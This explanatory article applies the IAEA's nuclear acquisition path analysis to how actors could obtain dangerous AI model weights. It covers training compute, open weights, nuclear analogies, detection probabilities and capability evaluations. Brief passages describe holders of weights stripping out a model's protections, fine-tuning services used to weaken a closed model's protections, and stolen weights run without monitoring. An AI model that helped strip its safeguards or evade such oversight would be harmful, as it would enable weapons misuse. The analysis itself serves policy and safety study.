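# Acquisition path analysis for dangerous AI models: how an actor could obtain the weights

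## What are model weights, and why compare them with fissile material?

Acquisition path analysis is a planning method of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. Analysts list every technically plausible sequence of steps by which a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon, and the agency uses the list to decide where to inspect. Analysts can similarly ask how a government, a criminal group or a single person could obtain an AI model with weapons-relevant capability, meaning the ability to materially help them make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon.

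Holding a model means having a full copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Writers on AI policy often compare the weights, or the chips used to produce them, with the nuclear material that the IAEA monitors.

### Weights, training and running a model

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, which uses a very long series of simple arithmetic operations to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The code that specifies these operations is fairly short. Nearly everything specific to the model is in its weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies the signals passing through it. A large language model has billions of weights or more.

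The weights start out as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them. For a language model, the program takes a passage of text, has the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The simplest update rule replaces each weight *w* with *w* − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

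*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to the process: data, algorithms and compute (processing power from specialised chips). Skilled people have to combine these. The main training run takes the most compute. Developers then improve the model with smaller rounds of further training, known as fine-tuning, during which the model usually learns to refuse harmful requests. The compute used in the main run has grown very quickly. By the figures in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, some ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier.

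Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run it, someone needs the file, the model's code and chips with enough memory to hold the weights. For this model, that means at least three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Bigger models need proportionally more, and small models need much less. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools now let people run compressed versions of published models on consumer hardware.

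Running a model takes far less computation than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text, while producing an answer takes roughly two operations per weight for each token of the answer. If the 100-billion-weight model was trained on ten trillion tokens, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, so training took as much computation as about thirty billion such answers.

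An actor who obtains the finished weights avoids the expense of training the model, as well as the work of collecting the data and developing the training method. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI threats, quotes researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who single out the weights for protection for these reasons. They say that acquiring the weights could, in some cases, give a malicious actor the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. A thief who lacks suitable chips or the code would still need to obtain them.

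### Holding a model and using one over the internet

Most people use an AI model without having a copy of it, either by typing into a website or through software that sends requests to the developer's servers over an application programming interface (API). The developer, or a cloud company working for it, keeps the weights and returns only the answers; such a model has closed weights. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can check who the customer is, filter questions and answers, keep logs and close accounts. The model's protections are these measures and the refusals it learned in fine-tuning.

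Other developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did this in January 2025 with R1, which it presented as a rival to the leading closed systems. Gomes argues for the practice because most countries cannot train a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability), and downloading one gives them some independence from foreign providers. He concedes that users can also strip the protections out of a downloaded model, and calls the benefit and the risk inseparable.

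A holder is any organisation or person with a full copy of the weights, however they got it. Holders include the developer, a cloud company that hosts the model, a university that downloaded it and anyone who has stolen it. Holding the weights gives an actor two things that an ordinary user account does not.

The holder of the weights can run the model unobserved on its own machines, so the developer has no requests to log and no account to close. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that this makes the model's use hard to monitor, because the monitor has to watch every running copy, and that a promising way to do so is to confine the weights to a few known buildings.

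The holder can also alter the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, warns that adversaries could remove a model's protections and strengthen its abilities in harmful fields. Outsiders can alter some closed models too, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Gomes cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers used such a service to weaken the protections of a closed OpenAI model. But the developer of a closed model can inspect fine-tuning jobs or withdraw the service, and it cannot do either for a copy on somebody else's machines.

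### Fissile material and the purpose of safeguards

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whose atoms can split in a fast, self-sustaining chain reaction. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb requires. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in reactors, and a separate plant has to extract it from the spent fuel. For most would-be proliferators, fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research that found access to design information was often not enough for a state to get a weapon. They also say that enrichment capacity is the main factor determining "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon.

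Inspectors therefore track the material. Safeguards are the measures by which the IAEA verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, mainly by accounting for who made it, how much there is and where it went. Monitoring the equipment alone would not be enough because the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are arranged, as Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how this works. Inspectors visit sites, cameras and unattended instruments count and measure material between visits, and the agency compares the results with what the state has declared. If the figures do not match, the agency first asks the state to explain, and it can request a recount, which sometimes requires the operator to shut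 down a process line. The agency has also moved from planning around each facility towards planning around the state as a whole, and it uses acquisition path analysis as part of that approach. These measures are meant to detect diversion. The IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, has no authority to enforce anything by itself.

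### The enrichment comparison

Sastry and colleagues give the comparison a full statement in an appendix on what they call the compute-uranium analogy. They set two production chains side by side. In the nuclear chain, mining yields yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and enrichment turns it into uranium of low or high enrichment. In the AI chain, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips yields a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both chains need heavy investment, both lead to things with peaceful and harmful uses, and each step is slow, difficult and expensive enough that an outside body might be able to watch it. Both also have numerical measures of quality, for which the appendix offers the level of enrichment on one side and operations per watt on the other. (The second figure describes a chip. It does not grade the finished model.)

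That scheme compares chips to yellowcake, which is odd because training doesn't transform the chips. A footnote in the same appendix acknowledges this and offers a second version. Training processes data, and the chips do the processing, so a single chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reason from nuclear precedent, but they compare enriched uranium with advanced chips rather than with weights. They want states to control chips as they control uranium, with export licences, inventories and checks on where each chip ends up. They compare the weights with sensitive information about weapons, which states protect by vetting staff and restricting access.

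| | Sastry and colleagues, main version | Sastry and colleagues, footnote | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yellowcake | Centrifuges | Enriched uranium |
| Training | Enrichment | Enrichment | No counterpart given |
| Finished weights | Low- or highly-enriched uranium | Low- or highly-enriched uranium | Sensitive weapons information |

If weights are like a weapon design, their loss is serious, but the actor still faces the main barrier of finding the scarce physical ingredient. If they are like enriched uranium, an actor who gets them has already passed the hardest stage. The amount of computing needed to run a model suggests that weights are closer to enriched uranium, at least for actors who can get a modest number of chips. Chips would remain an obstacle for someone who wanted to run a very large model, or thousands of copies of a smaller one. However, weights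 travel more like information than like uranium.

Most people who use the analogy are arguing for controls on chips. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and compares this with the centrifuge problem. He examines how governments could verify rules on large training runs by monitoring compute. Belfield, who also co-wrote the appendix, proposes an "IAEA for AI" backed by a treaty that would deny advanced chips to states outside the system. He argues that the AI supply chain is easier to police than the nuclear one because many steps in chip production have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use nuclear goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over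 many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

Controls on chips and training runs do not stop people from using model weights that have already been released, a gap that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. They find no obvious parallel to such a release in nuclear proliferation. Bomb designs are also easy to copy, but someone who has one still needs uranium. Published weights would let a person with moderate skill in machine learning bypass the computation that the controls were meant to ration. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for strong cybersecurity and for acting before highly capable weights are widely available. Building a dangerous model is only one of several ways to obtain one, so the weights need monitoring as well as the factories and data centres.

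Many critics reject the nuclear comparison as misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collects the usual objections: AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology; private companies lead its development; it changes quickly; software is hard to detect; and there is no agreement about its danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because it supplies concepts and because it is worth knowing when a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That defence suits acquisition path analysis fairly well, because a procedure for listing routes can carry over to AI even if the nuclear quantities attached to it do not.

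Two differences affect such a transfer. First, weights are digital, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that whoever gains access to them can copy and distribute them without the physical limits that apply to fissile material. Second, nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no equivalent for the capabilities of an AI model.

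Nobody appears to have published a full acquisition path analysis for model weights. The nuclear borrowings that Hatz describes include deterrence theory, inspection agencies, arms control treaties, controls on key inputs, reactor safety rules and liability law, but not acquisition path analysis. Applying the method to weights is therefore reasoning by analogy, with no established practice to check it against.

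## How does acquisition path analysis work for nuclear material?

For its first few decades, the IAEA mainly checked what states had declared to it. In the early 1990s, it learned that these checks had missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states led the agency to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole.

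The agency already had the right to ask about hidden material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. But inspectors had no good way to find undeclared material. In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, meant to help it verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The reform led to a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places in the states that accept it.

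Path analysis is older than these reforms. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), staff used it in the 1980s to work out how a state might divert material from each type of facility. They turned the results into the Safeguards Criteria, a checklist of inspection activities for each type of facility and material. But the checklist left out the objectives behind the activities, and inspectors came to focus on completing it. The checklist also took no account of differences between states. It was based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so a reactor in a country with no other nuclear industry required much the same inspections as one in a country with a large fuel cycle.

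The agency now writes a separate plan for each state, called a State-level safeguards approach, and uses acquisition path analysis to decide what the plan should cover. It first used one of these plans in 2001, though the Safeguards Criteria remained the main basis for inspections at declared facilities for years after that. By the end of 2022, it had plans for 133 states with comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

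### What counts as a path

The IAEA defines an acquisition path as a sequence of steps by which a state could acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material, in metallic form, suitable for a nuclear explosive. The glossary's example has three steps:

1. The state diverts spent fuel that it has declared.
2. It reprocesses the fuel, without declaring this, at a declared facility.
3. It converts the product to plutonium metal at an undeclared location.

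The path ends with the metal. Designing and assembling the weapon lie outside the analysis.

Analysts judge what a state could do and how soon, not whether it intends to follow any path. *IAEA Safeguards System*, Bytchkov and Cooley's review of the agency's current approach, reports that the agency treats a path as technically plausible if the state could complete it within five years. The agency applies the method even to states that nobody suspects. The 53 plans it had updated by 2016 include those for Monaco and the Holy See.

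A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses during processing, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (made by irradiating thorium) | 8 kg |
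| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The 25 kg figure for highly enriched uranium refers only to the uranium-235 in it. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains that much, as does 125 kg enriched to 20 per cent.

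The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon. These conversion times influenced how often the Safeguards Criteria called for checks, and the table compares the two.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting an abrupt diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
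| The same materials as oxides, other unirradiated compounds and mixtures, or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the state already has the plants it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the other parts of the weapon. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. Even so, the one-month goal is longer than the seven to ten days allowed for converting metal, so a state that started with metal could have finished the metal parts before a monthly check.

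### Turning the paths into a network

Most path analysis has relied on expert judgement. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, proposes a formal version whose results another analyst could reproduce. Germany's support programme for the IAEA paid for the work, which is best read as a proposal to the agency rather than a description of its practice.

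They represent a state's options as a network. Each node is a form of material, such as spent fuel or plutonium metal, and each edge is a process that leads from one form to another. The edges are of four kinds:

- diversion of material from an existing facility
- misuse of an existing facility to make or process material in secret
- undeclared import
- processing in a clandestine facility

Analysts start with a general network, which draws on an IAEA catalogue of the relevant materials and processes, and adapt it to the state. If the state has no enrichment plant, they delete the edge for misusing one. They never delete the edge for clandestine enrichment, because any state might build a secret plant. In a similar network from Hungary's support programme, presented in *Effect of State-specific Factors on Acquisition Path Ranking* (2014), material flows through pipes.

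Experts then grade every edge on technical difficulty, time and cost, each from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive). An edge's weight is the mean of its three grades, and a path's length, *l*, is the sum of its edges' weights. A computer program finds every path from the starting point to weapons-usable material by following each branch to its end before backing up to try the next, then ranks the paths by length.

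Length determines what a successful path is worth to the state:

d = l(shortest) / l(path)

The shortest path has a value of 1, and a path twice as long has a value of 0.5.

The inspectors enter the calculation through β, the non-detection probability. Each step has its own β, which depends on what the inspectors do about that step. Listner and colleagues multiply these to get the β for the whole path, so a step that nobody watches has a β of 1 and leaves the product unchanged. If the state succeeds it gains *d*, and if the inspectors catch it, it loses a penalty *b*. Its expected payoff from trying is therefore

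dβ − b(1 − β)

A state that complies gets zero, provided that the inspectors never accuse it wrongly. The path is unattractive when the expected payoff is below zero, which gives a simple condition:

dβ − b + bβ < 0
β(d + b) < b
β < b / (d + b)

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a state has two paths. On the plutonium path, it follows the three steps in the glossary's example. On the uranium path, it diverts low-enriched uranium, enriches it further in a clandestine plant and secretly converts it to metal.

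| Step | Difficulty, time, cost | Weight | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert spent fuel | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Reprocess it at a declared facility | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.6 |
| Convert to plutonium metal in secret | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| **Plutonium path** | | **2.67** | **0.24** |
| Divert low-enriched uranium | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Enrich it in a clandestine plant | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 0.9 |
| Convert to uranium metal in secret | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 0.9 |
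| **Uranium path** | | **5.33** | **0.73** |

The plutonium path is the shorter one, so *d* = 1. The state has a 24 per cent chance of completing the path unnoticed, so if the penalty *b* is also 1, its expected payoff is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52. The negative payoff deters the state from taking this path, even though inspectors would miss any single step at least half the time. The condition gives the same answer, because 0.24 is below the threshold of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

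The uranium path is twice as long, so d = 0.5. The threshold rises to 1/1.5, or about 0.67, because a smaller risk of detection is enough to deter a state from a less attractive path. But the chance of going undetected is 0.73, which is still above the threshold, and the expected payoff is about +0.09. On these numbers the state would do better to take the harder path than to comply. Inspectors who looked only at the easiest path would miss this, which is why Listner and colleagues keep the less attractive paths in the list. A modest improvement in detection would be enough to remove the incentive. If β for the clandestine enrichment plant fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the whole path's β would be about 0.65 and the payoff would be slightly negative.

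The result also depends heavily on the penalty. With b = 0.25 instead of 1, the plutonium path's threshold falls to 0.2, and a path with β of 0.24 becomes worth trying. The IAEA has little control over the penalty, because other governments decide what happens to a state it catches.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be accused anyway has less to lose by cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability α, and a false accusation lowers the state's payoff by f, then compliance is worth −fα instead of zero. This lowers the threshold to (b − fα)/(d + b).

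So far the inspectors' plan has been fixed, but in the full model they also choose which combination of steps to watch. Their outcomes, from worst to best, are a missed violation, a detected violation, a false alarm, and compliance with no alarm. The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy. In equilibrium, the inspectors may choose among several plans at random, which makes it harder for a state to exploit a gap. The program can then repeat the calculation under different budget limits to find the cheapest plan that reaches a given level of effectiveness.

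*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of the procedure on a hypothetical state, using a spreadsheet of the state's characteristics and software that listed and ranked the paths. Such a trial can show that the procedure runs, but not that the rankings match what a real state would do. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues) describes a November 2014 exercise that tested whether a similar approach could help verify arms control agreements, so there is some precedent for using the method outside safeguards.

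Because the shortest path always has a value of 1, a country with hardly any nuclear industry gets the same top score as one with reactors and a reprocessing plant. The values therefore rank the options within a state, but can't be used to judge which of two states is closer to a weapon. Averaging the grades can also hide an obstacle. A step that is extremely difficult but quick and cheap (3, 0, 0) has the same weight as one that is mildly unattractive in every respect (1, 1, 1), although the difficult step might stop the state altogether.

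### From paths to inspections

Once analysts have a list of paths, they set technical objectives, each of which is to detect a particular step. The IAEA illustrates this with a path much like the one in the glossary:

| Step | Technical objective | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Divert spent fuel | Detect the removal of fuel assemblies from declared reactors | Material accounting; inspections |
| Reprocess the fuel | Detect undeclared reprocessing in a research reactor's hot cell (a shielded room for handling radioactive material) | Inspections; checks that the facility matches its declared design |
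| Convert the product to metal | Detect undeclared conversion anywhere in the state | Analysis of open sources; visits under the Additional Protocol, where the state has one |

The measures change along the path because inspectors know less at each step about where to look. They know which reactors hold spent fuel, and they can count it. They know which hot cell could handle the fuel but have to work out whether anyone has misused the cell. The conversion could happen in any suitable building in the country.

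Another of the agency's examples is a state with a uranium conversion plant, a research reactor and no other facilities relevant to the path. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret site, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor and separate the plutonium in secret. None of the declared activities is suspicious, and the reactor may be too small to worry an inspector looking at it alone. Inspectors can use the analysis to connect the two facilities and look for signs of each of the four steps.

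The agency decides how much effort to spend on each objective based on the state's technical capabilities, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, how well inspectors can detect the step, and how many paths the objective covers. A step that many paths share is worth inspecting because one set of inspections applies to all of them.

Each objective also needs a performance target, which states how fully the inspectors should meet it. A target might be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The Safeguards Criteria used probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. Planners use the target to work out how often and how thoroughly to inspect, then put the activities into a yearly plan for the state.

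That last step was a weak point for some time. An IAEA research plan (2018) listed the ability to derive the frequency and intensity of inspections from performance targets among its top priorities. Bytchkov and Cooley also called for performance targets, arguing that without them nobody could evaluate how well the agency was carrying out its plans.

*PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, May 2026) describes a software tool that the IAEA has developed to make this work more consistent. Each state has its own evaluation group of IAEA staff, and the tool gives all the groups a standard method for path analysis and common goals for how well inspections should cover each path. The groups use the tool to set performance targets for the steps so that the whole path meets its goal. The tool then gives the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections that would meet those targets.

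Pathfinder follows earlier attempts at such software. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018) proposed a tool that would rank paths by their attractiveness to the state, and *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT)* (Miller, 2018) presented another from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Using the same software should reduce differences in results that come from teams following different procedures. It seems less likely to resolve disagreements about the facts, such as how quickly a particular state could build a reprocessing plant.

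### How reliable is the method?

Whether a path is included in the analysis can depend on how long analysts estimate it would take. With a five-year limit, changing an estimate from four years to six removes the path. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence and found that such estimates can be very uncertain and open to bias, which could make safeguards less effective and less efficient. Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) concluded that assessments of states' technical capabilities may be less objective than their advocates suggest. They recommended a sounder basis for deciding what is technically plausible, a formal treatment of each step's difficulty, and an assessment of the uncertainty in the information analysts collect.

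Formal models make the calculation consistent, but experts still supply the grades. Kim and colleagues say that replacing human judgement with algorithms is contentious, and they want evidence to settle the matter.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. Bytchkov and Cooley point out that each analysis depends on the judgement of the group responsible for that state, and that the agency does not share the finished plans, even with the states they cover. They want the agency to compare the plans and report more about how well the plans work, though they accept that it has to keep some things confidential. One reason for some secrecy is that a state could learn from a published plan which steps the inspectors watch least.

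The non-detection probabilities are a harder problem. At declared facilities, inspectors know what material is present and can calculate how likely they are to notice if some goes missing. But a clandestine plant could be anywhere in the country, and the clues to a secret import could be anywhere in the world. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that no model exists for estimating β in these cases and that many people consider it impossible. They still want numbers, because the agency has to divide its budget between inspecting declared facilities and searching for undeclared ones. In the example above, whether the uranium path was deterred depended on choosing 0.9 or 0.8 for a clandestine enrichment plant, a value nobody knows how to measure.

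They offer four ways to estimate it, the simplest of which is analogy. Inspectors who use every available measure at a declared facility have a non-detection probability of about 10 per cent, so the analyst assumes the same for undeclared facilities when every relevant measure is in use. If the agency applies only half the measures, the chance of detection falls from 90 to 45 per cent. The authors concede that these figures are hardly possible to validate. There is also no evident reason why searching a whole country should be as reliable as checking a known building.

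A Bayesian approach works from clues. The analyst estimates how likely a piece of evidence *B* would be if the state were carrying out a secret activity *A*, and how likely it would be otherwise, and then calculates

P(A|B) = P(B|A)P(A) / [P(B|A)P(A) + P(B|not A)P(not A)]

The inspectors raise an alarm if the result passes a chosen threshold. Simulating many cases shows how often they would miss a real programme. The problem is that the result depends on P(A), the probability of the activity before anyone has seen the evidence. Suppose that a clue would appear in 80 per cent of cases with a secret plant and in 5 per cent of cases without one. If P(A) is 1 per cent, finding the clue raises the probability to about 14 per cent. If P(A) is 10 per cent, the same clue raises it to 64 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the inspectors would raise an alarm only in the second case. To treat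 states equally, the agency would have to start with the same P(A) for all of them, which Listner and colleagues admit hardly reflects reality.

A third option is to take the known historical violations and calculate the share that inspectors missed. This needs no elaborate theory, but there are few cases to count. It also leaves out violations that nobody has discovered, so it probably makes inspectors look better than they are.

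The last proposal, called the process approach, divides the agency's analysis of information into five stages: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating. A failure at any stage can cause the agency to miss the activity, so the non-detection probability is 1 minus the product of the five chances of success. If each stage fails one time in ten, that probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. This approach would show the agency where to improve, but someone has to estimate each stage's failure rate, and the formula assumes that the failures are independent.

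The main model makes the same assumption when it multiplies the β values along a path. Multiplication is correct only if missing one step does not change the chance of missing the next, which may not hold. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might hide a diversion, including false records and material borrowed from another facility to fill a gap during an inspection. A well-organised deception could cover several steps at once, so inspectors who missed one would probably miss the others. Detection at one step can also raise the chance of detection at another, because an inspector who finds a small discrepancy at one facility will look harder elsewhere.

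The steps of the plutonium path had β values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which give a 0.24 chance of completing the whole path unnoticed if the steps are independent. If whatever hid the diversion of the spent fuel also hid every later step, that chance would be 0.5, and the state's expected payoff would rise from −0.52 to zero. If detection at one step made up for missed detection at another, the chance could in principle fall to zero. The three β values are consistent with any of these results, so analysts also need to know how detection at one step depends on detection at the others before they can say that a path is deterred.

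## What counts as success when the goal is a capability and not a quantity?

A nuclear path ends when the state has one significant quantity of material in metal form, which inspectors with access could weigh. A path to an AI model needs an endpoint too, because analysts cannot list the routes to something they have not defined. Having a file of weights is too broad a definition, because anyone can download thousands of models, and most would be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

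### Why there is no significant quantity of AI

A state that diverts 4 kg of plutonium from each of two plants has the 8 kg it needs, but the capabilities of AI models don't add up this way. Two models that can each solve half the problems in a weapons project may both be stuck on the same half, and a second copy of a model can't do anything the first can't.

Extra copies help an actor who has the chips to run them all, because they allow more attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Attempts on a real target may not be independent, since an early failure can alert the defenders. More attempts also don't help if the model cannot do the task at all.

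What a model can do depends on who is using it and how, whereas uranium enriched to 90 per cent is equally enriched whoever holds it. Enrichment is therefore an imperfect analogy for capability, although it might seem a closer match than mass because it measures quality. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show the most it can do. Methods include better prompts, tools such as a program for running code, further training, and more computing power for each answer.

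*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how computing power affects models' test scores. The researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five hard tests, gave them more tokens than such tests normally allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the scores rose between the usual token budget and the larger one.

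| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
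| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These averages combine very different results from different models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. Even so, the same weights can score quite differently under two budgets, and the size of the difference varies by subject. Feedback also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added about 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and about 9 points when they didn't. Someone attacking a computer network may get this kind of feedback from the target, because a break-in either works or fails, whereas a mistake in a laboratory can take days to show.

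### The endpoint as a combination

A workable endpoint has to include these circumstances. An actor reaches it when four conditions hold at once:

- It has weights whose capability is above a threshold for the weapon in question.
- It has the chips and software to run them for as long as the work takes.
- The model's protections are absent, or too weak to block the help the actor wants.
- It has a user who can get that help out of the model and act on it.

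A skilled user may manage with a weaker model, and more computing power can make up for a small shortfall in the weights. With the same weights, a team of trained biologists could pass the endpoint while a student fell well short of it. So analysts have to name the actor and the weapon before they can set the threshold.

The IAEA avoids part of this problem by ending its paths at the metal and assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else. An AI analysis could likewise assume a competent user with enough chips and no working protections, so analysts would only have to judge the weights. That is sensible if they want to miss nothing, but they would count models that only a few actors could use. They would still have to measure what the weights can do. Lawmakers, developers and researchers currently rely on several substitutes for that measurement.

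### Training compute

The simplest substitute is the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. This is the substitute most like a quantity of nuclear material, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it does not depend on prompts or users.

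Training compute measures the effort that went into a model, but the same effort can produce very different capabilities. Training GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the EU's threshold. Yet in early 2024, when GPT-4 was still among the leading models, the best of them could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The EU chose its threshold with more than weapons in mind, but it was too low to indicate dangerous cyber capability in that generation of models.

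A fixed threshold for training operations could miss a dangerous model, which would be worse than flagging a harmless one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the main training run. One is to let the model compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the count of training operations. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer training operations, so models below the threshold become more capable over time.

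In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring what training achieves instead of what it costs. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.8 means that the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37 to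 45 per cent.

Perplexity captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, but it can miss large gains in capability. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering, so a regulator tracking only perplexity would have seen almost no change.

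Outsiders also cannot check the published figures, because the test data come from OpenAI's private code. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, as The Vanguard USA and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) both report. Pachocki accepts that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. A regulator could use a perplexity threshold to decide when to test a model, but not to predict what the model would do for someone building a weapon.

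### Test scores

Developers test for dangerous abilities directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The company defines a level of capability at which a model could be misused to cause harm, matches it to a score on a set of tests, and treats a lower score as evidence that the model cannot cause that harm.

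One of the most demanding public tests is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that AISI built. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 across all runs. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

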